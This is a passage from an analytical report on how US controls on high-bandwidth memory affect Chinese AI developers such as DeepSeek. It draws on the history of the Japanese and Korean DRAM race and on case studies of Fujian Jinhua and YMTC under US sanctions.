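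Results from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* show that the lag also depends on the task. The figures are percentages, and the two American models are from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | V4.1-Flash | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder, science-oriented tasks) | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
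| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |

There is no lag on the first two tests and a large one on the other two. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself and left out Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which it calls top-tier models elsewhere in the paper. It admits that a gap remains on the hardest tasks and that similar scores do not prove equal ability. Easy tests make a lag look shorter than it is because every strong model scores close to the maximum.

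### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

Part of the explanation is that *k* = 25 compares one year of Huawei's production with one year of Nvidia's, rather than the chips available to individual developers. A Chinese developer also has older Nvidia chips, can buy from other Chinese designers and has rented foreign chips abroad, while Nvidia's output is divided among many competing companies and countries. DeepSeek's shortage relative to one American developer could therefore be much smaller than 25-fold, but no one outside these companies has the figures to calculate it.

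A developer can also concentrate scarce chips on a few training runs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 10 trillion trillion operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish that in four weeks.

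DeepSeek reportedly plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei 950DTs (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). On paper, these chips equal 80,000 H100s. They could repeat the run in under four days, or in two weeks if Huawei's software were only a quarter as efficient. Failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning add a great deal to the total computing needed. Still, one developer can have enough chips to pre-train a model of this size even if China as a whole is very short of them.

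Some of the difference may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes far less computing power than discovering the same abilities through trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. DeepSeek's papers describe distillation from specialist models that it trained itself, and outsiders cannot tell how much it gained from distilling American models. Distillation helps a developer stay close to the leader more than it helps it overtake, because the leader's answers show only what the leader's model can already do.

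A memory shortage also takes time to affect models. Chinese companies relied on stockpiled foreign HBM through 2025 and much of 2026, and a chip made this year may help train a model released next year. The lag measured so far therefore mostly reflects the earlier controls on finished chips. Any large effect of the memory shortage on the best Chinese models should appear from 2027.

### Serving models, agents and reinforcement learning

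Concentrating scarce chips helps a developer train one model but not serve many people. A tenfold shortage may delay its best model by a year or so, but it also means the developer can generate only a tenth as many answers at any moment. By the estimates in the section on Huawei, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have a combined memory bandwidth of about 3.9 million TB a second. Nvidia's would have about 47 million even if none were faster than a B300, so the gap in decode capacity is at least twelvefold.

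Users outside China may not notice the shortage, because anyone with Nvidia chips can download and run DeepSeek's models. In China, the shortage means higher prices or less use of AI by companies and the government. Controls could therefore limit the economic and military use of AI more than they delay the most capable model.

Agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, put particular strain on memory because they keep long histories in the cache and write many tokens. DeepSeek says that it compressed the cache so heavily because the use of agents is growing, and that large caches still strain HBM.

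A developer short of decode capacity can also make each agent think less, which lowers its performance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that raising the model's effort setting from 25 to 100 increased its scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 8.2 percentage points each, but made it write about 2.5 times as many tokens. Settings between 60 and 80 gave most of the improvement with less than half the tokens used at the maximum setting. A shortage of memory therefore reduces quality only slightly for everyday work.

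A memory shortage may hurt performance more on harder tasks. In results DeepSeek calls preliminary, teams of agents succeeded in up to 30% of attempts at ProgramBench, a set of large programming tasks, while single agents peaked at 20%. Teams do better partly by running more copies of the model at once, which is especially hard for a developer with little memory. If agents come to do much of AI research, the shortage would also slow the search for better algorithms.

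Reinforcement learning also depends on decode. DeepSeek credits V4.1-Flash's gains from reinforcement learning to more data, more tasks and more attempts, with no new training algorithm. It expects further progress to require larger models and more reinforcement learning, which would make the memory shortage a greater obstacle.

### Separating the memory rule from the chip rules

The December 2024 HBM rule is only one of several reasons Chinese models lag. Epoch AI notes that the lithography controls reduce both the number of Huawei's chips and the performance of each.

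The effect of each rule depends on the others, so their effects cannot simply be added up. If Chinese developers could buy any Nvidia chip they wanted, the ban on separate HBM stacks would hardly affect them, because the chips would come with HBM inside. With the chip rules in force, they need chips from Huawei, which needs HBM to make them.

By one estimate, Huawei had enough logic dies for about 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 but will make only 880,000. This 4.5-fold difference is a rough upper limit on the effect of the memory shortage, and it implies a delay of 13 months if computing power grows fourfold a year. If Chinese developers also had 1 million H100-equivalents from other sources, the difference would fall to 2.7-fold and the delay to between eight and nine months. Both figures assume that Huawei could have bought all the HBM it wanted without the export rule. It probably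 could not, so the rule accounts for only part of the delay. Better algorithms and concentrated training runs shorten the delay further for the best models.

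## The DRAM race of the 1980s and 1990s: Japan, Korea and Taiwan

How long the HBM control delays Chinese AI depends largely on how soon Chinese companies can make enough good memory themselves. The history of DRAM, the type of chip stacked to make HBM, gives some idea of how quickly newcomers learn. Japanese companies took the lead from American ones around 1980, and Samsung of South Korea took it from the Japanese in 1992, eight years after making its first commercial DRAM. Several other companies with modern factories and plenty of money went bankrupt or left the business.

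### How Japan overtook the United States

DRAM generations of this period took their names from the number of bits on a chip. A 4K chip held about 4,000 bits. A new generation appeared about every three years and held four times as many bits as the last: 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M and so on.

For years Japanese companies tried to copy the newest American chip, and each time they came close, the Americans brought out the next one. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) describes how they caught up. In the late 1970s they began developing the 16K chip and its successor, the 64K, at the same time, and they had a 64K chip in 1979, nearly as early as the Americans. They also put more effort into manufacturing than into design. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers and found that chips from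 the best American supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

The timing of investment mattered as much as quality. According to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996), American chipmakers held back on building new factories after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese newcomers filled the gap and had 40% of the 16K DRAM market by 1979. The same thing happened in the next recession, and by the end of 1981 Japanese firms had 70% of the 64K market. Between 1978 and 1985 they spent about 28% of their sales on factories and equipment, compared with 16% for American chipmakers. They could keep spending through a slump because they were divisions of large electronics groups, often with a bank as a shareholder, while most of their American rivals sold little besides chips.

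The American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%. Fifteen American companies had made 4K chips, but by the end of 1985 Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies still making DRAM for sale to others.

### The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement of 1986

American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping (selling abroad below a fair price) and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. Japan agreed to a settlement in July 1986 under threat of heavy US duties.

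One part of the agreement set price floors. Every quarter, the US Department of Commerce calculated a minimum American price for each Japanese company from that company's costs. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, was to stop sales below the floor and monitor prices in other countries. The other part was a market-share target. In a secret letter, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, up from 8.5% at the time.

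The first price floors relied on old cost data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheaper in Asia, and Irwin recounts stories of traders who flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, enough to save the buyer more than $40,000. MITI had no legal power to make companies cut production, so it issued forecasts of how much they should make and delayed export licences for companies that ignored the forecasts.

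In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. American officials attributed $135 million of this to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. Japanese companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely, and the United States lifted the tariffs imposed over dumping before the end of the year.

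#### What economists found

DRAM prices usually fall steeply after a chip's introduction, but the price of the 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes this mainly to a boom in computer sales, together with the production cuts, which by then had also reduced investment in new capacity. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated that the agreement had about the same effect on the 64K and 256K markets as a 25% rise in Japanese costs. It had a much smaller effect on the 1M chip, which was just entering production.

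Japanese producers gained the most. Analysts estimated that they made $1.2 billion on 1-megabit chips in 1988 alone, according to figures from the economist Kenneth Flamm that Irwin cites. Flamm also found that before 1986 they had jointly restrained output only when officials intervened over a trade dispute. From 1989 MITI intervened less, but American prices stayed well above the estimated floors. Irwin takes this as a sign that the agreement had made it easier for the companies to limit supply among themselves.

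*The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Baldwin, 1990) likewise argued that the price floor forced producers to cut capacity and turned the market into a cartel. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) points out that the floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign competitors. Because the floor was based on current costs, it also prevented chipmakers from selling a new chip below its current cost. Doing so may be sensible, since every chip a company makes lowers the cost of later ones.

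In the United States, Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM brought in as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profit in 1988. None of the companies that had left the market came back. A group of chip and computer companies planned a joint DRAM maker called U.S. Memories, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few buyers would commit money or orders. Irwin cites a rough estimate that American chipmakers gained $260 million, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion.

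The high prices also helped companies that the agreement did not cover. Irwin writes that the prices sped up the entry of the South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Shin calls the period a respite in which new entrants could earn back their early investment and keep competing.

A new agreement in 1991 dropped the price floors and kept the 20% target, which foreign companies reached in the last quarter of 1992. By then Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker. In April 1992 Micron had accused the Korean companies of dumping, but the final duty on Samsung's chips was only 0.74%.

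### Samsung's climb, generation by generation

Samsung decided to make DRAM in 1983, against the advice of South Korean government experts. A confidential report by a state research institute said that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income of more than $10,000 per person and a domestic market that bought more than half of the output. Japan was the only country in East Asia that qualified.

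Samsung had a working 64K chip by the end of the year. That cut its lag behind the leaders from ten years to four, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Chip Talk] Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. Two online histories, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor* (2009) and the unsigned *FAB / VOL. II*, track the gap after that, but they differ by six months to a year.

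| Generation | Samsung's chip | Lag in *Reducing the Time Gap* | Lag in *FAB / VOL. II* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | December 1983 | not given | about 4 years |
| 256K | October 1984 | 2 years | about 3 years |
| 1M | July 1986 | 1 year | about 2 years |
| 4M | 1988 | 6 months | about 1 year |
| 256M | 1994 | ahead of Japan | not given |

The size of lags like these depends on whether one counts prototypes or mass production. ETRI, a Korean state research institute, says the United States and Japan had prototypes of the 4M chip in 1985, which would put Samsung's 1988 chip about three years behind. But a prototype can come years before a product, and Samsung did most of its catching up between the two. In 1989 Toshiba had a sample of the 16M chip slightly before Samsung, and Toshiba's was much faster, but Samsung was the first to mass-produce the chip, in 1991. Samsung was also first with a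 64M chip, in 1992, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Chip Talk] The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*.

#### How Samsung did it

Samsung started by licensing the design of the 64K chip from Micron, which needed the money, and manufacturing technology from Sharp of Japan. It also hired Korean engineers who had trained and worked in the United States. Engineers who changed employers remained an important source of know-how. Shin credits the recovery of Hynix, now SK Hynix, in the mid-2000s partly to a senior engineer who had moved there from Samsung in 2001.

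In 1989, when South Korea was already a major producer, its chip industry still imported 97% of its equipment and 90% of its raw materials.

The rest of the Samsung group covered the losses, which had passed $300 million by the end of 1986, according to *FAB / VOL. II*. Shin reports that the memory business lost money in each of its first seven years and might have closed without this help. The group was large enough to afford the losses, with sales of $21.1 billion in 1987, close to Hitachi's $23.6 billion. Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM from 1988 to 1991, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba.

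Samsung also invested when others were cutting back. Around 1990, chipmakers had to decide when to move from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. Each larger wafer needed 1.4 times as much investment but yielded 1.8 times as much product. Samsung ordered early, during a recession, and received discounts that lowered the investment to 1.2 times that of a 6-inch wafer. Its investment per unit of output therefore fell by a third. It did the same with 12-inch wafers about ten years later and saved over 40%.

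Mistakes by the leading DRAM makers also helped Samsung. Chips had become so dense that the capacitor that stores each memory cell's charge no longer fitted on a flat surface, so designers had to either dig it into the silicon as a trench or stack it on top. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, got poor yields and had to switch to stacking halfway through development. Samsung chose stacking. Meanwhile, Japanese companies had come to see DRAM as a low-margin commodity and were moving money into other chips.

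### The learning curve

Making DRAM gets cheaper with practice, mainly because yields improve. Early in a chip's life as much as 90% of the output may be faulty, and with enough experience the figure can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow measured the effect with quarterly data on prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992, covering 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM. They found that costs fell by about 20% on average each time experience doubled. If *E* is a company's experience, its cost per chip is

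*c* = *c*₁ × *E*^(−0.32)

where *c*₁ is the cost at one unit of experience. The exponent comes from the 20% rate, since 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

Suppose a newcomer has made one-sixteenth as many chips as the leader, which puts it four doublings behind. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost per chip by 20%, the newcomer's cost is about 2.4 times the leader's (0.8 to the fourth power is 0.41, and 1/0.41 is about 2.4). At that disadvantage, it could hardly sell any chips at a profit.

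This calculation assumes that a company learns only from its own production. Irwin and Klenow found that it also learns from everyone else's, at about a third of the rate. In simplified form,

*E* = *Q* + 0.3 × (*W* − *Q*)

where *Q* is the number of chips the company has made and *W* is the number the whole world has made. The effect on the newcomer's position is large.

| Assumption (leader has made 16 units, newcomer 1) | Leader's experience | Newcomer's experience | Newcomer's cost relative to the leader's |
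|---|---|---|---|
| Companies learn only from themselves | 16 | 1 | 2.4 |
| They learn from each other, and no one else makes the chip | 16.3 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| They learn from each other, and the world has made 64 units | 30.4 | 19.9 | 1.15 |

The last row is the most realistic for the DRAM market of the time, when the rest of the world had typically made more than three times as much as any one company. In that row, the newcomer has a cost disadvantage of about 15%. That is enough to cause heavy losses in a slump, but a rich parent company can bear them for a few years, as Samsung's did. HBM has fewer makers, and SK Hynix takes about half of the revenue, so a newcomer to HBM would probably fall between the last two rows if knowledge spread as freely as it did in DRAM.

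Manufacturing knowledge may not spread to China as freely as it spread between countries during the DRAM race. Irwin and Klenow found that companies learned as much from foreign companies as from domestic ones, but could not tell how. Engineers changed jobs, companies formed joint ventures, and some of the knowledge presumably came with machines that everyone bought from the same suppliers. American controls now block sales of many such machines to China. Since October 2022 they have also barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production there, including advanced DRAM, without a licence.

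The 20% rate is also an average of estimates that range from 14% to 29% for different generations. Without any learning between companies, those rates would put the newcomer's cost at 1.8 to 3.9 times the leader's. The estimates are based on costs inferred from prices, market shares and a model of how the companies competed, not on actual cost data.

#### Why Samsung's lead lasted

Experience with one generation of DRAM did little to lower the cost of the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it helped substantially in only two of the seven cases. Seven new companies entered the market with the 64K chip, while five existing producers left. If experience had been the only factor, a newcomer could have started almost level with the leaders every three years, and no lead would have lasted long.

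Japan's lead lasted about twelve years. Samsung still had the largest share of the memory market when Shin wrote in 2015, more than two decades after it took the lead. Shin attributes this to Samsung having become better at bringing any new chip into production. Its designers and production engineers worked at the same site, and it learned to predict yields on trial lines before full production began. It also used the finer circuits from each new generation to shrink older chips. Its first 16M chip covered 127 square millimetres and the third version, at the end of 1995, covered 60, so each wafer held about twice as many. Competitors lost money on the 16M and 64M generations and had less to spend on the next.

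DRAM also became harder to copy. In the early 1990s, a DRAM chip had to meet only about ten technical standards for its commands and packaging. DDR2, a later and much faster type, had about 330, and the leading companies had the most influence over them. HBM is even less of a commodity, because each maker has to qualify its stacks with the processor's designer.

### The companies that failed

Catching up in DRAM was harder than the successes of Japan and Samsung alone suggest. Of the 32 companies in Irwin and Klenow's data, only Samsung and Micron still make DRAM in large volumes under their own names. Goldstar and Hyundai merged their chip businesses into what is now SK Hynix, which nearly collapsed in the early 2000s.

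Taiwan made the most determined attempt to follow South Korea. Powerchip, ProMOS, Nanya and others spent heavily on modern factories in the 1990s and 2000s, but they relied on Japanese, German and American partners for each new generation of technology. When prices collapsed in 2007 and 2008, they ran up huge losses. A 2009 government plan to combine them failed. Powerchip and ProMOS lost their stock market listings in 2012, and Powerchip turned to making chips for other companies. Nanya survived as a small supplier.

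Qimonda, a German company that grew out of Siemens' chip business, filed for insolvency in January 2009. It had stayed with trench cells long after the Korean companies chose stacked ones, and it ran out of money while changing to a new design. The new design was good enough that China's CXMT later built on it.

Elpida combined the DRAM businesses of NEC, Hitachi and later Mitsubishi, three of the companies that had once outcompeted American chipmakers. It received money from the Japanese government in 2009 but still went bankrupt in February 2012. Micron bought it the next year, which helped raise Micron's share of the memory market from 12.8% to 21.6%.

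Qimonda and Elpida could make advanced DRAM, but not cheaply enough to survive a slump against Samsung, which could cut prices to a level where its competitors lost money. Their bankruptcies are therefore good evidence that a newcomer would struggle to make a profit in an open market, but we can infer little from them about whether it could learn to make advanced memory. Taiwan's record is more discouraging for a newcomer, because its companies had money and the best machines and still did not develop leading technology of their own.

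### Why China's position differs from Korea's

The 1986 agreement resembles the HBM control only superficially. It regulated the prices and quantities of finished chips but left Japanese companies free to buy any machine or license any design, so its failure to revive American DRAM production is not evidence that denying technology fails. However, a restriction that keeps prices high helps producers outside its reach grow, as the Korean companies did after 1986. Chinese memory makers are in a similar position now that foreign HBM is scarce and expensive in China.

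Chinese HBM makers also have a home market that South Korean companies lacked. In 1989 Korean companies exported about 90% of the chips they made, so they had to match Japanese prices and quality. A Chinese HBM maker faces little legal foreign competition at home and can stay in business with much higher costs, especially with state support.

It also doesn't have to catch up completely. Samsung was four years behind the leaders in 1983. A maker that far behind in 2026 would be making HBM3, which has 40% of the maximum bandwidth per stack of HBM4. Huawei could build useful AI chips with HBM3 if it could get enough. Samsung needed eight or nine years to take the lead, but only about three to come within a year or two of the leaders.

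China has much worse access to chipmaking machines than Samsung did. Samsung could order the newest equipment from anywhere in the world, and suppliers gave it discounts. American toolmakers were eager to sell to their own country's competitors, and in 1985 an official of their trade association said that Japanese orders were keeping them alive. China cannot buy EUV lithography machines at all, and the December 2024 rule restricts the etching tools for TSVs. Chinese companies have to learn to make memory while other Chinese companies learn to make the machines, whereas South Korea put off making machines until it was already a major memory producer.

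The shortage of machines also makes inexperience a bigger handicap. Samsung could make up for a low yield by buying more equipment and processing more wafers, as long as its parent company paid. A Chinese factory that can't add machines doesn't have this option, however large its subsidies, until Chinese toolmakers can supply them.

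## Two Chinese memory makers under US sanctions: Fujian Jinhua and YMTC

Two Chinese memory companies lost the freedom to buy any machine they wanted when the US government put them on the Entity List. Samsung had that freedom while it learned to make DRAM. Fujian Jinhua was about to start making DRAM when it was listed in October 2018, and its project then stalled for more than five years. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) was already selling flash memory in volume when it was listed in December 2022. It lost 19 billion yuan the next year, but by 2026 it was the world's third-largest supplier of flash memory by shipments.

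### Fujian Jinhua

Jinhua, a state-backed company in Fujian province, had money but no experience with DRAM. In May 2016 it signed an agreement with UMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Jinhua would pay for the factory and equipment, UMC would develop a 32-nanometre DRAM process, and the two would share the results. 虎嗅网's *长鑫“同辈”，福建晋华的命运令人唏嘘* (2026) puts the cost of the first phase at about 37 billion yuan. Jinhua planned to start production in 2018, with a capacity of 60,000 wafers a month. CXMT, which started in the same year as the partnership, was still assembling its team, so the partnership looked like the faster way to start making DRAM.

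In 2017 Micron sued both partners in Taiwan and the United States, alleging that engineers from its Taiwanese subsidiary had taken DRAM secrets to UMC. American prosecutors later brought criminal charges. Their indictment alleged that one of these engineers had downloaded more than 900 confidential Micron files, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *PRC State-owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged with Economic Espionage*. Jinhua and UMC countersued in China, where a court ordered Micron in July 2018 to stop selling some of its memory products.

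Fujian Jinhua's Entity List entry took effect on 30 October 2018, before any American court had ruled on the alleged theft. In *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), the US Department of Commerce said that Jinhua was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity" and argued that this output, probably based on American technology, would threaten the survival of US companies that supply memory for military systems. The legal text on govinfo (2018) still allowed delivery of goods already on their way, but suppliers held back the machines they had not yet shipped.

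Applied Materials' staff left the factory on the day of the announcement, according to Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Two other American toolmakers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, also recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, left within days and abandoned work on a second production line. IBM, which had supplied the software that managed production, cut off contact.

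UMC's departure probably did the most damage, because UMC was developing the technology. It suspended the partnership two days after the announcement. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had returned to Taiwan. Jinhua's remaining production was due to stop by March 2019, when its imported materials would run out.

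UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua settled with Micron at the end of 2023. The South China Morning Post reported that an American judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data. The acquittal did not decide whether Jinhua belonged on the Entity List, since the listing was based on the threat to American suppliers.

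Jinhua now makes DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM. In November 2024, DIGITIMES's *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* named it among the Chinese companies expanding production. According to 虎嗅网, it has a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month and plans to reach 60,000 in 2026, eight years later than it first intended. It may still need outside technology to advance further. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* reports a claim by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, that the Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share its DRAM technology with Jinhua and two other companies.

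### How YMTC makes flash memory

Flash memory, also called NAND, keeps its data when the power is off, so phones and solid-state drives use it to store files. It is far slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have increased its capacity mainly by stacking memory cells vertically. They deposit many thin layers on a wafer and etch deep, narrow holes through them, and a memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer. All these layers belong to a single die, whereas an HBM stack consists of separate dies.

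A flash chip also needs control circuits to read and write the cells. Manufacturers traditionally placed them beside the cells, where they take up space, or underneath, where they have to withstand the heat of later manufacturing steps. YMTC builds the cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then joins the wafers by hybrid bonding, which connects their copper pads directly. It calls this method Xtacking.

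The factory can use the process that best suits each wafer and work on both at once. YMTC says the method makes a chip about 25% smaller, according to 雅萱 (2026), in *日赚3.7亿、募资330亿碾压长鑫！长江存储IPO招股书里的“冰与火*. The hard part is aligning the wafers precisely and bonding them reliably enough to get a good yield.

YMTC was founded in Wuhan in July 2016 and began mass-producing a 64-layer chip in 2019. It built the cells of its 128-layer chip in two sections because a single hole through so many layers was too hard to etch. A 232-layer chip followed in 2022. At the time, Samsung had only custom samples of a 236-layer chip, and SK Hynix had not begun mass-producing its 238-layer chip, according to 虎嗅网's *长江存储IPO，会是“王者归来”序章吗* (2026). YMTC had also passed Apple's tests and was about to become the third supplier of flash memory for the iPhone.

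### The 2022 controls and YMTC's recovery

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for sales to China of tools for making flash memory with 128 or more layers. Han and Ke report in *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA began withdrawing staff from Chinese factories on 12 October. YMTC's addition to the Entity List in December extended the licence requirement to everything else it bought that was subject to American export rules. YMTC lost its chance to supply Apple, along with much of its access to American machines, parts and servicing.

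| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 18.7 | 45.2 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Net profit (billion yuan) | −19.2 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 33.4 |

These figures come from YMTC's prospectus for a Shanghai stock market listing. They make both the damage from the controls and the recovery look larger than they were. Memory prices fell worldwide in 2022 and 2023, and 11.4 billion yuan of YMTC's 2023 costs were write-downs on unsold inventory, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026). In early 2026, YMTC's revenue was three times its quarterly average for 2025, but its average flash price was 2.7 times its 2025 level, so it was selling only about 10% more memory.

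Shipments are a better measure of YMTC's growth. *Chinese semiconductor thread II* cites a Nikkei report, relayed by tphuang, that put the company's market share at about 12% in 2025. Counterpoint figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* put its share of world flash shipments at about 14% by the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% for Samsung and 22% for SK Hynix.

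YMTC's prospectus ranks it third by both shipments and sales, using TrendForce data, but Counterpoint ranks it fifth by revenue. 财经杂志's *长存控股闯关IPO* notes that YMTC depends heavily on large Chinese customers and is weaker in the more profitable market for business storage abroad. The controls therefore still deprive it of some of its best customers.

#### A slower rise in layers

YMTC went from 64 to 232 layers in three years, but has added only 35 more since 2022. The table uses 虎嗅网's figures.

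| Company | Layers in 2022 | Layers in 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 232 | 267 | 15% |
| Samsung | 236 (samples) | 286 | 21% |
| SK Hynix | 238 (before mass production) | 321 | 35% |

All three companies slowed down, so the controls cannot explain the whole slowdown. But YMTC slowed the most, falling from level with the leaders to 17% fewer layers than SK Hynix. Layer count is an imperfect measure, since manufacturers can also place cells closer together or store more bits in each one. A company's best chip may also be a small part of its output. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC's overall output has a more advanced mix of layer counts than SK Hynix's.

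#### Where the tools came from

YMTC kept the American machines it had already installed and spent 96 billion yuan on factories, equipment and other long-term assets between 2023 and March 2026. Chinese chipmakers in general had been stockpiling foreign tools. Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the worldwide average for comparable machines rose by about 20%. Most of the difference came from Chinese companies buying more advanced models.

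Japanese suppliers had more freedom than American ones to sell to YMTC. An ordinary Entity List entry covers only goods subject to American export rules, and many machines made in Japan are not. Japan has also often imposed its own controls later than the United States. It is unclear how much of YMTC's recovery came from Japanese machines.

Chinese toolmakers filled some of the remaining gaps. They need to test a new machine in a working factory before they can sell it widely, and YMTC let them use its factories for this. Seventeen semiconductor companies have signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan in the Wuhan district where YMTC has its factories, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026). 虎嗅网 reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have also begun testing Chinese tools because their factories in China could lose access to American ones.

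Rhodium Group wrote in December 2024 that even Naura and AMEC, the leading Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools, were still well behind the cutting edge. It described a central US bet that yields at Chinese factories would fall to critically low levels without foreign help to maintain complex machines. This does not seem to have happened at YMTC. The company used 98% of its capacity in early 2026, and its cost per unit of memory was 9% lower than in 2025. A collapse in yield would have raised that cost sharply.

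#### Expansion plans

YMTC's two existing factories process about 200,000 wafers a month, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike*. A third factory was due to expand production in the second half of 2026. Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* reports that YMTC plans two more after that. Each of the three new factories could process up to 100,000 wafers a month, which would bring YMTC's total to 500,000.

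YMTC has told investors that it wants to be the world's largest flash maker by the end of 2027, which would require it to nearly double its market share in 16 months. In *China's YMTC projected to overtake SK hynix in NAND wafer input*, Jie (2026) makes the more modest projection that YMTC will process more flash wafers than SK Hynix by late 2027. The Nikkei forecast was lower still, at 15% of the market in 2028.

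### Korean licences and China's draft export rule

Other flash makers are now adopting wafer bonding. Kioxia of Japan began mass-producing chips with a similar design in about 2023, and Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use wafer bonding in their next generations of chips. 虎嗅网 reports that Samsung and YMTC agreed in 2025 to license each other's patents on hybrid bonding. Accounts differ on whether SK Hynix also signed an agreement with YMTC or only discussed one.

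On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that could affect these deals. It would add 40 technologies to China's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the design of three-dimensional flash memory would be among those requiring permission. The government was still accepting public comments and said the draft did not target any country.

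HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) says a design would need a licence if it meets any of three conditions:

- It uses wafer bonding.
- It transfers data at 1.5 gigabits a second or more.
- It stores at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre.

The rule would cover technology but not finished chips or solid-state drives. It would also cover DRAM technology, according to *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). DRAM would rarely meet the density condition, since ordinary DRAM stores well under 1 gigabit per square millimetre. But if the speed condition applies to DRAM in the same way, even DDR4 would meet it.

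DIGITIMES's *中國擬限制NAND技術出口 衝擊三星、SK海力士與長存專利合作* (2026) reports industry concern that the rule could disrupt the Korean companies' plans for their next flash chips. The effect on patent licences is uncertain. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and patents are published, but a licensing deal may also include unpublished manufacturing knowledge.

Beijing would gain some leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix, which supply most of the world's HBM. It could hardly use this to obtain HBM directly, because the two companies would still need American permission to sell it to China. They could also develop their own bonding methods, though YMTC's patents might make that slower or more expensive.

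### YMTC's plans for DRAM and HBM

YMTC reportedly wants to make DRAM as well. Borecraft says YMTC has sent out samples of LPDDR phone memory and will devote about half of one new factory to DRAM, which would be about 50,000 wafers a month at full capacity. These reports are second-hand, and the published plans for the money from YMTC's stock market listing do not mention a DRAM factory. The plans assign 20.8 billion yuan to upgrading the company's flash production lines and 12.2 billion yuan to research facilities.

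Even if YMTC never makes HBM, it could help Chinese AI developers by making LPDDR. Huawei's 950PR, a chip for processing prompts, probably uses this kind of memory. A second Chinese supplier could therefore provide memory for more of these chips, or free some of CXMT's capacity for HBM.

YMTC is also reportedly working on TSVs for HBM. Its affiliate XMC, another Wuhan chipmaker, is developing HBM, but Epoch AI expects it to make only a tenth as much as CXMT. In December 2024 the US government gave XMC a stricter kind of Entity List entry that can also block foreign-made tools. XMC therefore faces tighter restrictions on equipment than Jinhua did in 2018, although companies in allied countries may be exempt.

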